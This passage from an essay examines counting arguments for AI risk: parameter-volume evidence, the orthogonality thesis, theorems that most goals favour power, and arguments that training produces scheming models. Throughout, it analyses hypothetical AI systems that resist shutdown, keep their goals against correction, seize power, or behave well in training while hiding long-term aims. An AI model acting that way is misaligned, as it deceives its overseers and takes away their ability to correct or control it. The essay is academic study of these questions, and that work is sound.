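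Pakman and colleagues also argue that the tendency of networks to represent simple functions is a more basic explanation than volume. A set of parameters cannot generalise well or badly in itself, because generalisation depends on the data the network later receives, as in the single-neuron example. If networks tend to represent simple functions, good solutions have large volumes when the function we want is simple.

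### From small networks to language models

Counting functions should also fail to predict what large language models learn, because the failure does not depend on the details of these experiments. A language model can represent an enormous number of functions that fit its training text and produce nonsense on other text, but training does not produce them. It is much less certain how well parameter volumes would predict the functions that training does produce.

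Mingard and colleagues compared SGD with random sampling by training small networks up to a million times. Doing this for a large language model would take too much compute. Scherlis and Belrose's method needs only one trained model, but it measures the volume of a solution, not how often training reaches it. Fan and colleagues say they don't know whether their results for images extend to language.

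Language models also do not fit their data in the same sense as these classifiers. An image of a 7 has one correct label, but a sentence can continue in many ways, so even an ideal model would have some loss. We would have to compare the volumes of models below a chosen loss, and the result could depend on the loss we chose.

The usual starting distribution also no longer applies when developers train an existing model further. A company that turns a language model into an assistant starts from the parameters that earlier training produced, which occupy a minute part of the original space. A behaviour could be hard to reach from there despite having a large volume in the whole space, or close by despite having a small one.

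The experiments mostly tested networks on new images of the same kind as the training images, but we also want to predict what models will do with unfamiliar inputs. Many networks that fit the training data may agree on familiar kinds of images and disagree on unfamiliar inputs, as slightly shifted versions of Belrose and Scherlis's digit classifier did on random noise. To predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, we would need more than a list of the possible behaviours. We would also need to know how much parameter volume each behaviour has among the models that fit the data, and which of them training can reach.

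## The argument from the size of the space of goals

Writers on AI risk were counting possible minds long before anyone measured the parameter volumes of trained networks. They used these counts to support two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a highly intelligent mind could have almost any goal, and the second is that a mind people build will probably have a goal disastrous for us.

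### Possible minds and probable minds

*The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a map of all possible minds. Humans occupy a tiny dot on it because they share one brain architecture, and "AI" could refer to almost anything outside the dot. If we consider only minds that a trillion bits or fewer can specify, a statement that all minds have some property has 2 to the power of a trillion chances to be false, and a statement that at least one mind has it has as many chances to be true. Yudkowsky concludes that we should resist saying either that all minds do something or that none do. He argues that to predict what a mind will do, we have to work out how its particular makeup causes its behaviour.

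The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named this idea the *orthogonality thesis*: in principle, almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, which would help an agent count grains of sand as much as cure diseases. He explains in a footnote that the thesis is about logical possibility, not how easy it would be to give a superintelligence a particular goal. Bostrom also thinks we can often predict an AI's goals. For example, we might know what its designers wanted and that they were competent, or it might be a copy of a human brain and inherit that person's motives.

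Bostrom comes closest to a claim about probability in his conclusion. He writes that a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the decimals of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. But this claim is about engineering difficulty and doesn't depend on how many goals of each kind there are.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a page from an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, repeats Yudkowsky's count for minds of a million bits. It says that the space contains both AIs that make paperclips and AIs that are nice, and that the thesis does not predict which kind people will want to build. The page uses the thesis to argue that a nice AI is possible and that an AI that turns out badly will not automatically decide to be nice.

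Some critics reject even the existence claim. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that intelligence and values can't realistically be separated completely, because they evolved together in living things to serve survival and growth. This shared history is a reason to expect evolution to produce certain combinations of intelligence and values, but it doesn't show that other combinations are impossible.

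The claim about probability appears in a 2013 article that Gyges quotes. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence with a "randomly generated utility function" would do nothing we see as worthwhile with the galaxy. A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes. This forecast applies only to an AI whose goals are drawn at random.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, drops that condition. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes the book's claim that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". It also quotes the book's online supplement, which says that most goals that would make an AI enjoy playing a friendly role would not lead to good or even survivable results if the AI pursued them hard.

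*IABIED Book Review* divides the book's case into two claims: that human values are a tiny part of the space of possible goals, and that current training methods are too imprecise to reach them. The review compares this to a lottery, in which we can be confident of losing without knowing which number will win. That confidence depends on every ticket having the same chance. The small share of goals that match human values makes reaching them unlikely only if training is imprecise, so the argument needs separate evidence about how precise training is.

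### Nobody draws minds at random

Most ways of arranging the parts of a car do not make a car. We still expect a factory's next product to be a car, because the factory does not arrange the parts at random.

Gyges makes the same objection to the argument about minds. A civil engineer can tell whether a bridge will hold without listing every possible arrangement of steel and concrete. The closest thing to a random mind in modern AI is a large untrained network, which outputs nothing useful. Developers start from human writing and earlier models and make changes step by step, so the relevant minds are the ones they can reach this way. A commenter in MinibearRex's 2012 discussion thread on Yudkowsky's essay had already asked about this much smaller set.

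Gyges also argues that "vanishingly unlikely" makes sense only as a comparison of the sizes of two regions, since researchers always have some chance of solving an engineering problem. Here Gyges leaves out the book's argument about poor aim. If training had almost no influence on an AI's goals, the range of possible goals would matter a great deal.

When a process is aimed fairly well, the outcomes that matter are those close to the target. Most of a factory's faulty cars, for example, are cars with a bad part rather than heaps of metal. Yudkowsky and Soares think a near miss would still be disastrous, because human values are fragile. The review gives the example of a future in which an AI preserves everything we value except conscious experience, so there is nobody to enjoy the rest. Their claim is about the goals closest to ours, so the size of the whole space of goals doesn't support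 it.

Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, apply the supplement's reasoning to a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. Many goals could explain this, including a plan to poison everyone, and one could say that most possible goals related to sharing cookies are not generous. But we assume the colleague is being kind unless we have specific evidence of a plot. The comparison shows that listing possible motives is not enough to predict which one someone has. However, we trust colleagues partly because we know a lot about human motives, and part of the dispute is whether we can rely on similar knowledge about AI.

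Defenders of the argument can accept that nobody draws minds at random and still hold that training leaves an AI's goals largely undetermined. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky contrasts goals with beliefs. Training can correct a system's false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions. But a system with the wrong goal may behave exactly as its developers want throughout training, which leaves no error to correct. Training could then make a system highly capable while barely constraining its goals.

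Barnett and colleagues think training determines much more than this. Natural selection can shape a brain only through the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a network directly, so they compare it to learning within one person's lifetime. Someone who grows up in a culture that condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. This is a good reason to doubt analogies with evolution, but it doesn't show how precisely training determines an AI's behaviour in situations unlike any it has met.

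The size of the target is also disputed. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith accepts that an AI with slightly wrong long-term goals would create a nearly worthless world if it had the power to pursue them to the extreme. But he thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions safely and refuse opportunities to seize power. Many different motives could produce that behaviour, including quite alien ones. Carlsmith compares this to an image classifier, which can be reliable enough to use even if it labels some pictures differently than people would. He still considers it extremely dangerous to depend on alien motives in AIs that are smarter than us.

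### Counting the measures

In May 2026, members of an online forum debated whether Bertrand's paradox undermines the argument. A critic argued that "a random goal" is as undefined as "a random chord" until we know how the process selects goals. A defender replied that the choice of measure hardly matters, because friendly goals are rare under almost any measure not built to favour them.

The critic called this a counting argument about counting arguments. Saying that something holds for "almost any measure" requires comparing the sizes of sets of measures, and we have no more reason to treat all measures as equally likely than to treat all goals that way.

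The second count can repeat the first. Suppose there are ten possible goals, only one of them good, and every way of dividing the probability among them is equally likely. On average the good goal gets a probability of 1/10, just as it would if we counted goals, and it has a 1 in 512 chance of getting more than 1/2. Both figures are the same for each of the other nine goals, so neither depends on anything particular to the good one. In general, averaging over many measures produces a single measure, which we would have to justify like any other.

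The critic also considered all the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse. Only a tiny fraction of these organisms would have legs, and most might be little more than blobs of brain. But evolution often produces animals with legs, because legs are useful. The critic thought we don't know how hard it is to set up a process that favours AIs that won't kill us as strongly as evolution favours legs.

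The defender's reply would also imply that language models don't write English. English sentences are extremely rare under almost any measure on strings of letters that ignores human writing. Models write English because developers train them on text that contains it. The defender is right that a measure favouring friendly goals must include a lot of specific information about people, but developers choose training data to supply such information. The question is how much of it affects the model's goals.

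Some defenders say that no serious version of the argument gave all goals equal weight, and that they themselves give simpler goals more. The forecast then depends on the weights instead of the count. Suppose we give each goal a weight of 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, where *n* is the length of its description in bits. If describing the goal of calculating pi takes 1,000 bits and describing human values takes 10,000, calculating pi gets 2<sup>9,000</sup> times as much weight.

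But the length of a description depends on what the system can already represent. If a network represents a million concepts, picking out any one of them takes only about 20 bits, however long it would take to describe that concept from scratch. Carlsmith points out that language models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, from human text, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motives. Natural selection could not make humans care directly about genetic fitness, because until recently humans had no concept of it. Carlsmith acknowledges that a system can understand a concept without caring about it.

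### Selection measured in bits

Selection can multiply probabilities by enormous factors, so it may make an acceptable outcome likely even when such outcomes are a fraction as small as one in 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> of the space. We can compare the fraction with the strength of selection by taking logarithms. One bit of selection doubles the probability of an acceptable outcome, so if acceptable outcomes make up a fraction 2<sup>−*k*</sup> of the space, it takes about *k* bits of selection to make one likely.

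For example, suppose a process receives *m* yes-or-no answers about its target and then succeeds with probability *P*. If we replace the answers with coin flips, all of them will happen to be right with probability 2<sup>−*m*</sup>. The process therefore still succeeds with probability at least 2<sup>−*m*</sup>*P*. If coin flips give it no better chance than the original count does, this cannot exceed 2<sup>−*k*</sup>, and so

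*P* ≤ 2<sup>*m*−*k*</sup>.

An even chance of success requires at least *k* − 1 answers. With *k* − 10 answers, the chance is at most one in 1,024. When *k* is 20, blind search needs about a million tries, but 20 well-chosen questions can be enough.

| Target | Share of possibilities | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| The 28-character line from *Hamlet* | one in 10<sup>40</sup> | 133 |
| A working protein, by a figure creationists use | one in 10<sup>77</sup> | 256 |
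| 30,000 different car parts, each in its own place | one in 10<sup>121,000</sup> | 403,000 |
| One particular mind of a million bits | one in 10<sup>301,030</sup> | 1,000,000 |

Engineering and evolution routinely supply this much selection. Specifying which of 30,000 places a car part belongs in takes about 15 bits, so 30,000 such instructions are enough to assemble the car. In a population where half the offspring die before reproducing, selection can at most double a genotype's share in one generation, which is one bit. The protein in the table would therefore need at least 256 generations, and in practice many more, because useful mutations have to arise first. In 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura estimated that natural selection accumulates about 0.29 bits per generation, or roughly 10<sup>8</sup> bits since the start of the Cambrian period, which would offset odds of one in 10<sup>30,000,000</sup>.

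AI training can also supply many bits. If people choose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs of a model's answers, they provide up to 100,000 bits. At only one bit per word, a trillion words of text could provide a trillion bits, enough to specify one of the largest minds in Yudkowsky's count. These are upper limits, because much of the information is repetitive and a network can store only a limited amount.

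Success also depends, however, on which bits training sets. Suppose it takes a million bits to specify a mind, and the mind is safe if and only if 100 particular bits have the right values. If training sets the other 999,900 bits correctly and leaves those 100 to chance, the chance that the mind is safe is only one in 10<sup>30</sup>. Setting just those 100 bits correctly would guarantee that it is safe.

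Real networks don't store goals in a separate set of bits, so training for competence may also shape a model's goals. But if a model whose goal is to help people would give the same answers in training as one whose only goal is to get good ratings, even a billion ratings of those answers cannot distinguish them. A single situation in which the two behave differently could provide more information about their goals than all those ratings.

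The size of the target also affects how many bits training has to supply. If safe instruction-following is 2<sup>50</sup> times as common as exactly right values, as it might be on Carlsmith's view, training has to supply 50 fewer bits to reach it.

A huge ratio of bad goals to good ones therefore does not show that AI will be dangerous, because selection may supply enough relevant bits to overcome it. Evolution, engineering and language models have overcome other huge ratios, but this does not show that AI will be safe, because selection in those cases acted directly on the property in question. Organisms that worked badly left fewer descendants, and models that wrote bad English had a higher loss. These successes do not show whether training acts as directly on an AI's goals.

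The defender in the forum debate gave some purely illustrative numbers that show how little the original ratio contributes to a forecast. A random superintelligent network might be friendly with a probability of one in 10<sup>9,999</sup>. Starting from a model trained on human text might raise this to about 20%, and further training to about 50%. On these numbers, training on text supplies about 33,214 relevant bits and the further training supplies 1.3. If training on text had supplied just ten bits fewer, the probability after that stage would have been about one in 5,000 instead of 20%. With two bits more, it would have been 80%. A useful forecast of this kind would require knowing the effect of training to within a few bits out of 33,000, and we can't learn that by counting random networks.

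## Theorems that most goals favour power

Bostrom thinks an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi could be dangerous even without any hostility to people, because it could calculate more digits with more computers, and none once someone switched it off. Many different final goals call for the same means, such as staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged and gaining resources. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that a wide range of intelligent agents would therefore pursue these means. Later writers often group them together as "power".

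Researchers have tried to prove versions of the claim that most goals favour power. Their theorems replace the vague space of all goals with a small mathematical model in which "most" has an exact meaning.

### A robot with an off switch

The usual model is a *Markov decision process*. It has a finite set of states and a set of actions. Each action leads to a next state, either for certain or with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A *reward function* *R* gives each state a number. A *policy* chooses an action in every state, and its value is the total reward along the path it produces,

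*R*(*s*<sub>0</sub>) + γ*R*(*s*<sub>1</sub>) + γ²*R*(*s*<sub>2</sub>) + …,

where the discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher value. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, keep the states and actions fixed and ask which actions are optimal as the reward function varies.

Suppose a robot can shut down, or go through a door and then choose between room A and room B. Wherever it ends up, it stays forever. If it maximises its average reward over a very long run, only these three end states matter. We can assign the rewards 10, 5 and 0 to them in six ways.

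| Shutdown | Room A | Room B | Best end state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Shutdown |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Shutdown |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Room A |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Room A |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Room B |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Room B |

Shutting down is best in two cases and going through the door in four. With *k* rooms there are (*k* + 1)! ways to assign *k* + 1 different rewards, and *k*! of them put the highest reward on shutdown. The share that favours the door is therefore

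1 − *k*!/(*k* + 1)! = *k*/(*k* + 1).

With 99 rooms, it is 99%.

Turner and colleagues call all the rearrangements of a reward function its *orbit*. They say "most" reward functions favour the door over shutdown if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour the door as favour shutdown. The proof takes each reward function that makes shutdown the best end state and swaps the rewards of shutdown and room A, which makes room A best. The swap never turns two different functions into the same one, so at least as many functions favour the door as favour shutdown. A similar proof works in larger environments when one branch contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in the other.

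They define the *power* of a state as the reward per step that an agent could get from there on, averaged over many reward functions. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2. The doorway has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. States with more options usually have more power, but entering the more powerful state is not always better. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because for the rest the more powerful state is a detour.

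Turner and colleagues conclude that agents that maximise average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They only conjecture that such agents would also gather resources at others' expense. They acknowledge in a footnote that their definition of "most" gives every member of an orbit equal weight, though people may be more likely to specify some reward functions than others. Designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but Turner and colleagues think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

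### From optimal agents to trained ones

Real agents are rarely optimal, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the result does not require them to be. The paper studies decision procedures with adjustable settings, such as the rewards a programmer assigns to outcomes. A procedure is *retargetable* if, for every setting that leads to shutdown, *n* different rearrangements of it lead to something else, and no two of the resulting settings are the same. Each orbit then contains at least *n* times as many settings that avoid shutdown as lead to it. For the robot with two rooms, *n* is 2. A procedure that shuts down whatever its settings is not retargetable.

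Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player explores a temple and collects items. Suppose an agent has learned to reach a key in the first room and a sword a few rooms away. If the programmer rewards keys more than swords, the agent stays in the first room, and if the programmer swaps the two rewards, it leaves. DQN, an early learning algorithm for such games, never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of item rewards could make it leave. They speculate that better algorithms will be more retargetable, and that most reward settings will therefore produce agents that seek power.

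However, retargetability also gives developers control. If swapping two rewards reliably sends the agent for the key instead of the sword, developers can choose which one it gets. The fact that most settings lead to an outcome makes that outcome likely only if developers choose settings roughly at random, or if the settings don't have the effects developers expect.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to account for training in the theorem by considering all the goals that would make an agent's behaviour in training optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fitted the agent's behaviour. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

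Krakovna and Kramar then imagine an agent in a new situation from which it cannot return to any state it saw in training. Rewards for the new states had no effect on its behaviour in training, so we can rearrange them and still have a goal that fits that behaviour. The agent receives the shutdown state's reward only once, but it can receive the rewards of other states repeatedly. If it can keep returning to any of *n* such states, and it discounts future rewards little enough, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit favour avoiding shutdown.

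The proof assumes that no reward is negative. To see why this matters, suppose the agent's only alternative to shutdown is to stay in another state forever, and γ is 0.9. Staying there is worth ten times that state's reward. If both rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown is better only 5% of the time. If they are random numbers between −1 and 1, shutdown is better half the time, because the other state's reward is often negative and shutdown lets the agent avoid it.

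Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training is equally likely to give an agent any goal consistent with its training. This implies that what the agent wants in new situations is unrelated to what it wanted in familiar ones. The main dispute about training is whether that is true, and the theorem assumes it is. Krakovna and Kramar list this assumption among those that future work should examine.

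Turner has since become much more critical of the original approach. That approach treats an agent's reward function as its goal, but in reinforcement learning, reward is a signal that changes a network's parameters, and the trained network need not pursue reward. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) writes that thousands of hours spent on power-seeking theorems were misdirected because of the idea that such training produces reward maximisers. Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about goals that a system represents internally and uses to plan, but no longer thinks that studying optimal policies was the right approach.

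### What random desires favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow asks what we could predict about an AI if its desires were random. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, who gives every "world" a number for how much she likes it. A world is a complete way things could turn out, including what she chooses. We don't know her numbers, but we have a probability distribution for each one. These distributions all have the same average and are symmetric around it, and learning some of the numbers wouldn't help us predict the others. Sia chooses the act with the highest *expected utility*, the average of her numbers weighted by how likely the act makes each world.

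For any two acts in a one-off decision, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one. If she can either seize resources or leave them alone, random desires make her equally likely to do either. With *n* acts, an act is best only if she prefers it to every other act, so no act has more than a 1/2 chance of being best. Gallow proves that each has at least a 1/2<sup>*n*−1</sup> chance.

Gallow does find three biases. One is toward acts that leave less to chance. If Sia's numbers for all worlds follow the same bell curve, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to

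√(Σ *P*(*W*)²),

where *P*(*W*) is the probability that the act leads to world *W*. This is 1 for an act with a certain result and 1/2 for an act with four equally likely results. A wider spread makes an act more likely to be the best, and also more likely to be the worst. If Sia has one act with a certain result and two with four equally likely results each, she chooses the certain one about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%. Gallow sees no reason to think that wiping out humanity would leave less to chance, since people's response would be hard to predict.

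Another bias is toward acts that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia sees one of ten prizes each day and must take it or wait for the next. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, she has a 90% chance of waiting on the first day. The arithmetic is the same as for the robot and its rooms. Gallow therefore agrees with Turner and colleagues more than their titles suggest. An act has an advantage if it leads to further choices, although a single act has none merely because it increases power.

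However, a bias toward choices does not imply a bias toward survival. Suppose Sia can stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette, and faces the same choice after each round she survives, for up to ten rounds. She has eleven possible plans, because she can stop before any of the ten rounds or play them all. If she is equally likely to adopt any plan, she has a 10 in 11 chance of pulling the trigger at least once.

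Sia's remaining bias is toward keeping her desires. Suppose she can keep them and choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new ones that will make her choose *a*. This gives three possible worlds, two of which she can reach by keeping her desires. If the values she assigns to all three come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two-thirds of the time. An agent with this bias might resist people who want to correct its goals, but Gallow notes that those people might help it in other ways.

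Gallow concludes that these biases at best weakly support the view that superintelligence would probably be catastrophic. But this conclusion depends on assuming that Sia's desires for different worlds are independent. If she wants as many paperclips as possible, how much she likes a world depends largely on how many paperclips it contains, so she will tend to prefer worlds in which she has more metal. For such goals, seizing resources could be best far more than half the time, so Gallow's even odds need as much justification as Turner and colleagues' claim that most goals favour power.

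### Dreamland and permuted values

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the theorems would not establish a danger even if their assumptions were true. He distinguishes the claim that power would help agents achieve their goals from the claim that they would pursue it. Money would help him achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he had no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the law matter too. The argument for catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, that many agents would pursue so much power that getting it would permanently disempower humanity. An agent that resists shutdown need not go that far. It might resist because it wants to keep helping people.

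Thorstad also shows how easily the count can be reversed by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave. In each state, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 100 states and there are only two rooms outside it, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 100 out of 102 cases, or 98%. By the reasoning used to predict resistance to shutdown, most agents would now choose Dreamland over the rooms.

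Defenders of the forecast could accept this, but then developers could remove the danger by offering Dreamland to their systems. Defenders could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same and value them alike. If all 100 states must have the same reward, Dreamland counts as a single state and is again best in a third of cases. But the same question then applies to the rooms. If the robot doesn't care about the difference between A and B, they also count as one, and shutdown is best half the time. As in the row of ten states, the share depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Here the right division depends on what the agent cares about, which is what we wanted to predict.

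Thorstad's other objection is that we learn little about how an agent got its values by rearranging them. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Helping has the highest value in only 6 of the 24 ways to arrange these numbers. A crime has the highest value in the other 18, and adding more possible crimes would raise that share. But this doesn't make it likely that the person could easily have grown up to prefer crime, because upbringing doesn't assign values to acts at random.

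This undermines the step from permutations to probabilities, but it doesn't show that AI training works as well as a good upbringing. Thorstad expects a superintelligent system to learn enough about morality to prefer its own shutdown to disempowering humanity. But a system can understand morality without caring about it, so this prediction also needs evidence about training.

### What survives without the count

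The best defence of the theorems is that they describe incentives across goals and were never meant to show which goals a system will have. On this reading, Dreamland is not a counterexample, because the theorem correctly implies that most reward functions favour it. Forecasting a system's behaviour also requires a premise about training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues separately that many goals give an agent reason to seek power and that training would reinforce such goals. The second claim rests on a proposed mechanism in which a system behaves well because it expects penalties for misbehaving, and the resulting high rewards strengthen the goals behind its behaviour.

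On this reply, the mathematics still holds but no longer supports the forecast. One part of instrumental convergence, however, does not depend on counting goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, compares options by the sets of *lotteries* they make available, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. If one option allows every lottery that another does, and more, an agent that maximises expected utility can do at least as well with it, whatever the agent's goals. Survival roughly meets this condition, because a surviving agent could usually get the same results as a destroyed one by doing nothing. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes strictly prefers the option with the larger set.

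These results apply to every goal, so no choice of measure can reverse them. Dreamland doesn't affect them either, since an agent there can no longer bring about the outcomes available outside. But Tarsney accepts that real options are rarely this easy to compare, because most choices open some possibilities and close others. An agent that fights its operators to stay on, for example, gives up the outcomes that depend on their trust. Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can order every pair of options without information about the agent's goals. The ranking is more useful for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which would let them bring about almost any outcome.

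Even then, an agent has to weigh power against the risk of seeking it. Suppose an agent values its favourite outcome at 1, which absolute power would let it reach, a failed attempt to seize power at 0, and cooperating with people at *u*. The agent does better by trying to seize power only if its chance of success is greater than *u*. An agent that wants to turn the solar system into paperclips might have a *u* of 0.01, so a 2% chance would be enough. One that mostly wants to do its assigned work might have a *u* of 0.99, and would need more than a 99% chance. If an agent's favourite outcome requires that people stay in charge and that it never seize power, even certain success would be worth less than 1 to it, and might be worth less than cooperating.

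## The counting argument for scheming

An agent that would lose an open fight for power can wait for a better chance. If it knows that its developers are still training it and will change its goals if it misbehaves, it has a reason to do whatever they reward until that chance comes. This behavior is called scheming. It affects the count of goals because a schemer can score well in training no matter what it wants in the long run.

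### Counting only the models that score well

Suppose developers train a model to collect gold coins in a game, over many short runs called *episodes*. A model whose only goal is paperclips has no reason to collect coins, so it scores badly and gradient descent changes it. The models that score well aim for coins, or for something that always appears with coins in the training levels.

Now suppose the model has *situational awareness*, meaning here that it knows it is in training and how training works. If it wants as many paperclips as possible over all time, it may conclude that collecting coins now will protect that goal until it is free to act on it. If it does, it scores as well as a model that wants coins. The same reasoning works for a model that wants staples or happiness over all time. Far more goals are now compatible with a high score, even though the game and the rewards haven't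 changed.

This count covers only models that score well, so it does not assume that anybody draws minds at random.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, gave a version of this argument in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* ("Deceptive alignment" is another name for scheming.) Hubinger compares three kinds of well-behaved model to three Christians. Christ does what God wants because he wants the same things. Martin Luther does it because he wants to follow the Bible. Blaise Pascal does it because he fears punishment if he doesn't. The argument then runs:

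1. Only one set of values matches God's exactly, so there is essentially one Christ.
2. There are more Luthers, because different copies or readings of the Bible would serve equally well.
3. There are far more Pascals, because a Pascal can care about anything at all in the long run.
4. It therefore takes fewer bits to pick out a Pascal from all possible models, so training will probably find one.

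Hubinger calls deceptive alignment the default outcome and the source of most of the existential risk from AI. Besides making the counting argument, Hubinger expects changes toward deception to greatly improve a model's performance, according to *distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, a summary of the talk. The summary accepts that deceptive models need more computation, but doubts that developers could penalise computation without making their models uncompetitive.

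Critics replied that "one Christ" can't be literally true of a neural network, because many parameter settings give the same behaviour. For example, we can reorder the 1,000 units of a layer, along with their connections, in about 10<sup>2,567</sup> ways without changing any output. But we can do the same to a Pascal with a layer of that size, so the reordering multiplies both counts by the same factor. The ratio changes only if one kind of model has more parameters that are free to vary without changing its behaviour.

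### The strict and hazy versions

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith sets out a similar argument and calls it the *strict counting argument*:

1. A model that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal to score well. In the coin game, it has to want coins, something that nearly always goes with coins, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can have any of a very wide range of goals that extend beyond the episode, provided that scheming is a good way to pursue them.
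3. There are therefore more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers.
4. So, other things equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith doubts the last step and explains why with an example about restaurants. In a later version of the example, a city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, and all we know about Bob is that he ate out on Saturday. The probability that he ate Chinese food is 91% if every restaurant is equally likely, but 33% if every cuisine is equally likely. People often choose a cuisine first, and training might similarly favour one class of models over another, regardless of how many models each class contains.

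Training might easily overcome even an enormous majority of schemers. Carlsmith imagines 2<sup>100</sup> schemers for every non-schemer, and a training process in which each step can at least halve the remaining possibilities. A hundred steps would offset the majority, and a large training run may have over a million. However, a step helps only if it favours non-schemers.

The version that persuades Carlsmith more is the *hazy counting argument*, which has only two steps:

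1. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, if scheming is a good strategy.
2. So, without some further account of why training won't select a schemer, the possibility deserves substantial weight.

The number of possible schemers still matters here, but it does not directly give a probability. A model might also seek reward because it wants the staff who built it to get raises. Carlsmith would give that possibility little weight by default, because it requires one particular goal. He admits that the hazy argument is informal, and worries that scheming may seem likely to him partly because people around him take it seriously.

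Based on these and other arguments, Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25%. His estimate is for a model that pursues goals coherently, has situational awareness and is somewhat more capable than a human. The model is trained by standard methods, first on text and then by reinforcement learning on varied, long real-world tasks. He expects the risk to rise as models become more powerful, and to fall if developers use shorter tasks.

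Counting also matters in arguments about the path training takes. Suppose a model's goal is to get gold coins within the episode, but the goal is slightly off, so the model doesn't get the highest reward. Gradient descent might correct the goal, or it might extend it to gold coins over all time, which would give the model a reason to seek high reward. Carlsmith worries that schemers' goals are so common that one of them will probably be the closest goal that gets more reward. But earlier training has pointed the model toward coins within the episode, so a better version of that goal may be closer. Gradient descent also works by tiny changes, and a slightly longer-term goal might not increase reward until the model is ready to scheme.

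### Three objections from Belrose and Pope

Belrose and Pope quote the strict argument and first object that the same reasoning wrongly predicts that ordinary networks will memorise their training data instead of generalising. A network that generalises has to implement a fairly specific function, while one that only memorises can do almost anything on new data. There are therefore "more" networks that memorise, and by the counting argument training should produce one. It usually doesn't, as in their example of a network that learned to add. They make the same objection to the hazy argument, by which memorisation should have deserved substantial weight because there are lots of ways to memorise the data and score well.

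They also reject the principle of indifference in general, citing Bertrand's paradox and the cube factory. They argue that its success with coins and dice is no evidence for it, because people design dice to be fair and would use some other object if coins weren't fair.

Belrose and Pope's remaining objection is to *goal realism*, their name for the view that goals come first and explain behaviour. Some discussions of scheming treat a model this way, with one part that holds its goal and a separate part that pursues whatever goal the first part holds. If goal realism is true, Huemer's rule might allow us to spread probability evenly over goals but not over behaviours, so the argument about scheming could succeed where the one about memorisation fails. They favour *goal reductionism*, the view that a network learns many habits suited to particular situations and that "goal" is our summary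 of the resulting behaviour.

They doubt that training would build a separate slot for a goal. An engine that could pursue any goal would have to store information that its current goal never requires, and engineers usually get better results by training a whole network for its task than by assembling reusable parts. Even an explicit objective inside a system may not describe what the system does. In their example, a hospital uses a language model to propose plans for an operation and a second network to pick the plan least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough proposals, the system might exploit a quirk of the second network and choose a plan in which staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. They see no reason to expect a plan to blackmail the hospital's administrator.

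Belrose and Pope also discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots. In its natural surroundings the frog eats equally well either way, so evolution cannot select one aim over the other. They reply that this selection is unnecessary, because evolution only has to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. This is a good answer for a frog in a pond, but not for one being thrown black pellets in a laboratory. Likewise, a schemer is dangerous because it would behave differently in a situation that training did not include, namely a real chance to take power.

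Carlsmith replied that people plainly do have goals in the relevant sense. Someone buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there and can work out that the ticket will help. He thinks that if models become that goal-directed, they don't need a neat slot for goals to scheme. He agrees that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if a model's "goals" were only a loose summary of its habits.

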